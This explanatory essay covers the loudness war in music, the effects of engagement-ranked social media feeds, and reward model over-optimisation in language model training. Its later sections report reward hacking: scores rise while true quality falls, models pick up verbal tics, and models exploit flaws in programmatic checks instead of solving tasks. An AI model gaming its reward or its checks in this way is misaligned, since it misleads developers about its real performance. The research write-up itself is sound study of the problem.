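Deruty and Pachet found that a track's average level depended more on its year of release than on its genre, and that genres that lasted several decades got louder too. This is evidence against the idea that the average rose because a few loud genres became popular. Competition across the whole industry could explain the pattern, but so could new limiting tools that reached every studio at about the same time. Țînț and Drăgulin point to heavier bass as another cause. Bass takes up a lot of the available signal, so a producer who wants more of it at the same loudness has to limit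 harder.

### Listening tests with and without matched volume

Listeners at home can set the volume themselves. If they turn a loud record down to a comfortable level, it loses its advantage, but any damage from the limiting remains. A test that plays both versions equally loud therefore reflects home listening better than one that leaves one version louder.

Croghan tested both situations with rock and classical music. When compression made the music louder, listeners with normal hearing preferred mild compression on average. When she equalised the loudness, mild compression made no difference to their quality ratings, and they liked heavier compression less. Individual listeners varied. So the appeal of mild compression seems to have come from the added loudness, much as brightness makes a screen more appealing in a shop.

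However, listeners preferred mild compression even when the versions differed in loudness. A company that tested records on listeners like these would have stopped at mild compression. This suggests that other people's approval drove the heavier compression. Deruty and Pachet report that many artists and producers ask for more loudness during *mastering*, the final processing before release.

Other researchers have not found clear harm. In *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music*, Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen (2014) played people original recordings and more heavily compressed remasters. Listeners showed no preference for the originals and did not rate them as having more depth. They also answered inconsistently when they heard the same music again, so they may not have noticed much difference. Remastering often changes the tone and stereo effect too, and Hjortkjær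 and Walther-Hansen suggest this is one reason people blame compression for changes it did not cause.

Other tests also suggest that limiting is hard to hear. In one, 49 untrained listeners could not reliably detect limiting of up to 12 dB, twice the amount in the example above. Twenty mastering engineers did better in a similar test but averaged only 17 correct answers out of 24.

Some compression may improve music. Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde gave 130 listeners 13 pairs of recordings with matched loudness. The results suggested that people preferred moderate compression to none, ordinary compression to limiting, and compression on separate instruments to compression on many sounds at once. In much of the loudness war, engineers went against these preferences by applying strong limiting to the finished mix.

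The type of music probably matters too. In *The Effect of Dynamic Range Compression on Loudness and Quality Perception*, Wendl and Lee (2014) used limiting to reduce the gap between peak and average levels from 15 dB to 9 dB in 1 dB steps. Ratings of loudness and quality both changed, and the two were correlated for rock and jazz but not for electronic music. In Croghan's second experiment, which simulated hearing aids for people with hearing loss, industry-style limiting harmed classical music but not rock.

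None of this settles whether compressed music becomes tiring over an album or a year of listening. Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen's clips lasted only 15 seconds, as Science 2.0's *Few musical victims of the loudness war after all* points out. Longer clips would make it harder to remember the first version while hearing the second, but many critics say fatigue takes longer than 15 seconds to set in. The same article raises the possibility that people may have been judging recordings by their waveforms, since the waveform of a heavily limited recording looks like a solid block.

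The loudness war is therefore a well-documented case of escalation, but there is much less evidence that listeners minded the result. Matched tests give some reason to think that heavy compression exceeded what people prefer, but almost no reason to think that moderate compression did.

### Loudness normalisation

Streaming services can remove the advantage of a loud recording without persuading anyone to make quieter ones. In *loudness normalisation*, the service measures a track's average loudness and turns the whole track up or down to a common target. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) lists recommended levels of −14 LUFS for Spotify and −16 LUFS for Apple Music.

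If the averages of −14 and −8 in the earlier example are LUFS values, a service with a target of −14 leaves the first version of the song unchanged and turns the second down by 6 dB. The two now sound equally loud, but the drum hits in the second are half as high. In the game between the two producers, this adjustment removes the 2-point reward but not the 1-point loss, so each does better by leaving the track alone. Chatbot leaderboards use a similar remedy when they statistically correct votes for the length of answers.

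A quiet track can be harder to adjust. If its peaks already reach full scale, the service cannot turn it up without limiting those peaks. A lower loudness target makes this less common but also makes everything play more quietly, which can be a problem on a phone in a noisy place. Grimm, who analysed 4.2 million albums with the streaming service Tidal, recommended −14 LUFS for mobile listening and −18 or lower for stationary equipment. He also recommended adjusting each album as a whole, so that a quiet song stays quieter than the songs around it. Tidal adopted the recommendation and reported positive results.

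The default setting matters too, as it does for televisions. Vickers argued that Apple could remove most of the remaining reason for the loudness war by switching on Sound Check, iTunes's normalisation feature, for everybody. By 2024 the major streaming services had normalisation on by default, according to the mastering engineer Ian Shepherd, writing for Production Expert. The services wanted to stop complaints from listeners startled by sudden jumps in volume.

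### Why new releases stayed loud

Deruty and Pachet extended their curves beyond 2014 and estimated that between 2017 and 2026 most measures would return to their levels from before the loudness war. That has not happened in the charts. The hits of 2020 were on average 0.8 dB quieter than those of 2010, a drop that Țînț and Drăgulin attribute to normalisation. But they were no less compressed, since the average gap between peak and average level was 9.3 dB in both years.

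More recent figures are also high. In *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters*, about 79% of finished tracks were louder than Spotify's recommended level and almost 92% were louder than Apple's. Shepherd wrote in 2024 that mainstream releases routinely reached −8 LUFS, the average for the hits of 2010, or louder. Mastering The Mix's *Mastering Trends for 2026* analysed the 15 most-streamed songs on Spotify in 2025 and puts their loudest few seconds at −6 to −7 LUFS, compared with an average of −7.1 for Țînț and Drăgulin's 120 hits. Mastering The Mix sells audio software and its sample is tiny, but its figures don't suggest a return to the loudness levels of the 1980s.

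Shepherd's explanation is that the people who make records still hear them without normalisation. In an informal poll in a Facebook group about audio, more than 75% of artists, engineers and producers said they switched it off to hear the music as it really is, compared with 17% of ordinary listeners. When a producer compares a new track with a rival's with normalisation off, the louder one still has its old advantage, even though most of the audience will never hear the difference in volume. Shepherd also sees people ask every day how to make their recordings as loud as a favourite artist's.

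Taste may explain some of the loudness. An article in Sound on Sound, *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War*, considers whether loudness has become part of the style of certain kinds of music. If so, producers might keep the dense sound for its own sake, as they might keep heavy bass.

The listening tests suggest a simpler reason why producers still use moderate limiting. If most people cannot hear it, producers lose very little by continuing. Normalisation removes the reward for making each record louder than the last, but it gives producers no strong reason to use less limiting than they already do.

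*8 Bits to End the Loudness War* proposes a file format that can store peaks above full scale instead of cutting them off, so producers could still make loud recordings without losing the peaks. The file normally plays as the loud version, but listeners can recover the peaks by turning down the digital level before the sound reaches the converter. This would make the choice of loudness reversible, like a television's picture settings, but only if producers released their music with the peaks intact.

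## Social media feeds ranked by clicks and reactions

Social media posts compete for a place near the top of each user's feed. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by *engagement*, which means the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time they expect each post to get from that user.

### How a platform ranks posts

A model trained on past behaviour looks at each post the platform could show and estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. Engineers give each action a weight. The platform multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

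score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets using ten predictions of user behaviour, including the chance that a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). X counts a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026).

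Suppose a platform has three posts to rank and counts only likes and replies. The likes and replies in this table are invented.

| Post | Likes per 100 views | Replies per 100 views | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30 | 2 | 32 | 84 |
| A local news report | 15 | 1 | 16 | 42 |
| An angry post about a political party | 5 | 6 | 11 | 167 |

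The angry post moves from last place to first, although users behave exactly as before. It overtakes the photo once a reply counts for more than 6.25 likes. Some people may be replying to tell the author to stop, but the formula gives their replies the same weight as a joke between friends. So a feed can become angrier because of how the company weights approval signals, even if users' tastes stay the same.

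### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological feed served as a baseline because it reflected whom people had chosen to follow, without the ranking.

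Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and reported their own. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the political side they didn't belong to, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

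| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement feed also made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). All these differences were statistically significant.

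Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. A company that judged its feed by time spent would therefore have kept a ranking that selected political tweets its users said they wanted less. This conflict with users' stated wishes was limited to politics. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed as a whole, and its tweets made them happier (+0.12) as well as angrier.

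People's stated preferences may not be their considered ones either. Participants answered right after reading each tweet, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

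### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers used the same answers to build a third feed. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20, breaking ties at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed users fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

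Milli and colleagues reduced this side effect by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. The feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. However, they had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked around half of those. A platform could search far more posts for civil ones from political opponents.

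Platforms already collect some stated preferences through survey questions and buttons such as "Show less". Users answer surveys far less often than they click, so stated preferences are harder to predict. In the meantime, platforms could choose more carefully among the signals they have.

Epstein and colleagues compared the personal values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds, such as caring, tradition and security. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but posts that X moved up the feed tended not to (−0.15). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for the posts X moved up was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

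Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, with average correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. This could be because people often reply to posts they object to. If so, weighting replies heavily would fill a feed with posts the user wants to argue with, and each reply would bring more such posts. This explanation still needs a direct test. The data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of their recorded actions.

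### Facebook's emoji reactions

In 2016, Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons beside the "like" button (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). The ranking then counted each of these reactions as five likes, because posts that drew many of them tended to keep users engaged.

According to Nieman Lab (2021), an employee warned early on about the risks of this weighting. Posts likely to draw strong reactions were also more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait. Facebook had given "angry" reactions extra weight to increase engagement, but eventually cut their weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active on the site as before.

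Popular accounts of this episode can exaggerate the role of anger. Reason magazine points out that "love" had the same extra weight as "angry" and that people clicked it about 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". Most of the bonus therefore went to posts that people loved. However, 1,000 "angry" clicks still earned a post as many points as 5,000 likes.

People who write posts can also adapt to a ranking. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on internal documents about an earlier change to Facebook's algorithm, which the company made partly because users had begun to interact less. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. Some European parties told the company they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

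This could produce escalation, much as competition between record producers did. The documents describe a shift in that direction but do not measure a rise that continued year after year. Politicians also have other reasons to sound angry, and may find it convenient to blame an algorithm.

### How engagement can rise while users lose out

Besides provoking anger, a feed can increase engagement by keeping people scrolling through posts they neither love nor hate. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's impulsive side can prolong a session that their forward-looking side would rather end, much as a party guest keeps eating potato chips despite wanting to stop. Users in the model who foresee this may stay away altogether.

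A simplified version shows how this works. The forward-looking side decides whether to open the app, and the impulsive side decides after each post whether to read another. Let the first post be worth 12 points to the user and later ones nothing, and let each post cost 1 point of the user's time. If p is the chance of reading on after any post, the average session lasts 1/(1 − p) posts, so its value is:

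value of a session = 12 − 1/(1 − p)

| Chance of reading on | Posts per session | Value to the user | Does the user open the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 80% | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| 95% | 20 | −8 | No |

Each step down the table makes sessions longer. A company that moves from 80% to 90% doubles its engagement and its users keep coming back, so retention doesn't reveal the problem either. At 95%, the app is no longer worth opening, and users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues describe engagement as rising steadily until people suddenly go "cold turkey". Users may need a few weeks to realise that the app isn't worth opening, so a short A/B test would end with the 95% version ahead.

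If later posts were worth 2 points each, the same move from 80% to 90% would raise a session's value from 15 to 20 instead of lowering it from 7 to 2.

### How Google measured lasting effects

Google had a similar problem with ads on its search pages. Showing more ads brings in more money immediately, so a short A/B test tends to favour it. But the extra ads are usually worse than the ones Google would have shown anyway, and people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O’Brien and Tang (2015) developed ways to measure this learning at Google, which they called *ads blindness*. They used *ads sightedness* for the opposite effect, when good ads teach people to look at ads more.

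Running an A/B test for longer doesn't show whether a difference in clicks comes from the pages or from a change in the users, because one group sees more ads than the other throughout. The researchers therefore showed one group more ads for a period, then gave both groups identical pages. If the first group still clicked less often, the earlier ads must have changed its behaviour.

They also found a way to measure learning while a test was still running. One group saw the extra ads every day. Each day the researchers also picked a new set of users to see the extra ads on that day only. Both groups saw the same pages, but only the first had had time to learn from them, so the difference in their clicks measured how much people had learned so far.

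In a hypothetical case, extra ads raise revenue by 10% at first, but users gradually become 15% less likely to click. Revenue then settles at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times its original level, a loss of 6.5%. Google found a reversal of this kind. After experiments on mobile phones in 2013 and similar studies, it halved the number of search ads on mobile, and its measures of user experience improved dramatically. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, adds that showing more ads also made people less likely to keep using the service, and that fewer ads earned Google more money in the long run.

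This is evidence about clicks and revenue, and only indirectly about what users prefer. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), by the same researchers, suggests using its methods to study other habits, such as how often people visit a website. A social media company could use them to study how a new ranking affects visits. This would detect users who had begun to stay away, but not those in the third row of the table above, who get little from the app and keep opening it.

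### Experiments with other rankings

Researchers have also changed the feeds of real users, mostly to look for changes in political attitudes, especially *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

Simply removing the ranking seems to do little. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users engaged less, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

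In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the other way did not significantly change their views, and neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation.

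People on the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off. Switching to a chronological feed therefore does not return a long-term user to where they started. This is a little like the shopper whose idea of normal brightness rises with each new screen, but the feed also changes the list of accounts the user follows, and perhaps their taste as well.

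Other researchers kept the algorithmic feed but moved particular posts up or down. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 users, with altered feeds in the last seven days. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, then showed some users fewer of these posts and others more. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

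People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger also fell or rose by about 5 points out of 100, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

The researchers found no significant effect on engagement. But users who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts in their feeds, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, they are large enough to matter to a platform.

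Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 American election, they tested five alternative rankings against the ordinary ones on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants. Some promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, or posts that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to value. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

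Together the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which may have weakened the effects.

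Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise even the time people spent on the site, at least on desktop computers.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media over the previous two weeks, by 0.038 standard deviations. Such a report is closer to a considered judgement than a click is, so people may not prefer a feed that is better for politics. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging stereotypes about each party. Both added posts from accounts that users did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and moved toxic ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant decline in users' reported experience.

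## What happens when a model of human preference is optimised too hard

A social media feed can only rearrange posts that people have already written, but a generative model can produce whatever its reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any the human raters saw. Early in training, a higher score usually means better answers. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimisation*.

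Measuring this requires knowing how good the answers really are at every stage, which takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of people.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They used most of these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy alone and checked the results with the gold model.

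They applied optimisation pressure in two ways, through *best-of-n sampling* and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a request and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Only reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

The usual measure of pressure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares how likely each answer was before and after optimisation. If q is an answer's old probability and p its new one, then:

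KL = average of log(p / q), taken over the answers the optimised system now produces

The logarithms are natural ones. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is zero. A system that kept only a tenth of its former output, in the same proportions, would have a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

### How true quality rises and falls

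Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fitted the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality over the starting model is:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b the later losses. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method. The values a = 1 and b = 0.2, which are illustrative rather than measured, show how the best-of-n curve behaves.

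| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Quality peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers. The decline after the peak is slow, and losing the whole gain would take 200 billion answers, far more than anyone would generate. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly safe way to use an imperfect proxy.

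Reinforcement learning can move a model much further because each update starts from the result of the last one. Its quality curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at a gain of 1.36 when d = 2.7. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to d = 4.5. The formula cannot be exact very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

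The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 answers, so it is unlikely that they had merely found a curve flexible enough to fit their data.

Larger proxies did better under both methods. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew while *b* shrank, so quality peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever its size. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both.

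KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement, since a model can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

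The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold standard was itself a model. Unlike human raters, it never contradicted itself, and it had the same basic design as the proxies, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. The experiment also covers only the gap between a reward model and the choices it learned from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between those choices and people's considered preferences.

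### How training sharpens a mild preference

Optimisation can also exaggerate a trait when the reward model makes no mistakes at all, as in the example of raters split 51 to 49. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, training changes each output's probability as follows:

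new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model produces plain and colourful pictures equally often, and the reward is 0.4 higher for the colourful ones. By the Bradley-Terry rule, about 60% of raters would pick the colourful picture from a pair.

| k | Colourful pictures | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
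| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.60 |

The percentages match those for 1, 5 and 10 rounds of the picture-choosing loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, because each round has the same effect as raising k by one. At k = 1 the output happens to match the raters' 60-to-40 split. At k = 10 almost every picture is colourful, although 40% of raters would pick the plain one.

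Even if the reward has no error, as in the table, training can favour the higher score more strongly than the raters did. This alone could make image generators produce over-saturated pictures.

The KL column shows why a limit on KL divergence offers little protection. A trait that starts out in half the outputs can spread to every output at a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. In the best-of-n example, true quality kept improving up to a KL divergence of 6.25. A developer who stopped training at that peak would have avoided over-optimisation but could still have a model with one trait in almost every output.

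### When errors in the proxy matter

Optimising for an imperfect proxy does not always make quality rise and then fall. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer exactly one point too high and still ranks them correctly.

In *regressional Goodhart*, selection picks out lucky errors. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise. The answers at the top are partly good and partly lucky, so their true quality is lower than their scores. If quality and noise are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, then:

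expected true quality = proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality rises half as fast as the score, but it still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain why true quality eventually falls.

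*Extremal Goodhart* can make quality fall because optimisation moves outputs outside the range in which the proxy tracked quality, as in the brightness example. Rewarding length can fail this way too, if longer answers were better throughout the training data but extra words eventually stop helping. *Embedded Agency* compares the two problems to interpolation and extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curves, the part that b describes, to this mechanism.

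An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has this feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table applies the same exponential formula as before.

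| k | Share of the rare answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 94% | 0.63 | 0.43 |

At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre common answer with the good one, but later it replaces the good answer with the rare bad one. The reward rises with each row of the table. Someone who checked the reward model on ordinary outputs would have found little wrong, because only one in fifty of them is the rare bad answer.

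Errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies for human preference that made different kinds of mistakes. When a proxy reversed the ranking of the best answers, results looked acceptable at a low KL divergence but collapsed at a higher one. A proxy that ranked the top 10% correctly but misjudged the rest came close to the best possible result.

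Random errors can also make answers worse if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, answers near the top of the proxy's ranking can get worse as their scores rise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such *heavy-tailed* errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward within a KL limit and be no more useful than before training. The reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails, so the result is more relevant to future reward signals than to present ones.

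### Qualities that the proxy leaves out

Some proxies omit things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case, with a content recommender as one example. The recommender's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A number represents each of these, and total value is the sum of the four numbers. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the numbers can add up to no more than 100.

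Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Their squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. The designer can measure only revenue and engagement quality, so the system maximises the sum of those two by giving up diversity and well-being equally.

| Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
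| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation is an improvement, because the system previously gave too little weight to revenue and engagement. After that, further optimisation sacrifices too much of the qualities the proxy doesn't measure, and users end up worse off than when it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. However low a level of total value is chosen, a system that maximises the proxy will end up at or below it, provided at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. They argue that at any state above that level, the system could still reduce the omitted quality a little further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. The highest proxy score must therefore occur at or below the chosen level.

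The theorem has several assumptions:

- People want more of every quality, and resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- The proxy always rewards more of the qualities it includes, and nobody changes it during optimisation.
- The system eventually pushes the proxy score as high as it can go.
- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the possible states above any given level of value form a compact set.

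In a real product, an omitted quality may be unable to fall far enough for the theorem to apply. For example, a photograph that is entirely white has no more detail to lose. The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit, so developers cannot use it to work out how soon they would have to stop optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every omitted quality steady, so that a higher proxy score means higher total value, but this requires some way to protect qualities that nobody has listed. The second is to change the proxy as circumstances change. In the example, the designer could stop at 5 each, or start rewarding diversity once it became scarce. The paper shows that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing and people can respond before it changes too much.

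### Over-optimisation in current training

Developers now train models for mathematics and programming largely with rewards that a program can assign by checking an answer or running a test. They still need reward models for open-ended work, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied two such tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients and to write short stories. The reward model for counselling had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, and the one for fiction from people's choices between stories.

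The reward-model scores rose throughout the 200 training steps. However, the model's score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and its score on a writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. These benchmarks are also proxies, but the training did not optimise for them.

The model also developed odd habits. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rater who saw only one reply that began with "Okay" would have no reason to object. Others cannot easily check the counselling result, because the training data and reward model are private.

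A similar decline can occur when developers score answers against a written checklist, or *rubric*, instead of using a reward model trained on choices. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

DPO also over-optimises, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted results from DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation.

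Companies have encountered over-optimisation in their own training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a Chinese reasoning model of the same name, reports that training with a reward model for helpfulness led to higher reward scores but worse performance on complex reasoning. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes over-optimisation as a recurring pattern in RLHF, in which the training score looks good while results on outside tests peak and then decline. He adds that models trained with rewards that a program can check may exploit flaws in those checks instead of solving the task, so replacing human preferences with a program does not remove the risk.

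### Early stopping, KL penalties and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. This would have prevented the 0.32-point loss in Baldo and colleagues' counselling model. But developers can't tell from the reward score that the peak has passed, so they need another measure of quality.

Lambert describes how Anthropic checked for over-optimisation. Its researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against the first reward model and scored its outputs with the second. If only the first score keeps rising, the language model is probably exploiting errors peculiar to the first reward model. The check would miss a bias that raters show in both halves of the data, because exploiting it would raise both scores.

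Developers more often rely on the KL penalty, the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert calls it the main control in practice. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, true quality was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

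How far a model can usefully move also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the gain in true quality that grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain distance, more optimisation brings no benefit unless the developer collects more data. Even then the benefit is small, because a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%.

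They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve fitted the best gold scores closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, and they selected among existing answers without training the language model.

An *ensemble* combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. One method used the lowest of the five scores for each answer, and another used the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In some tests, they also reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

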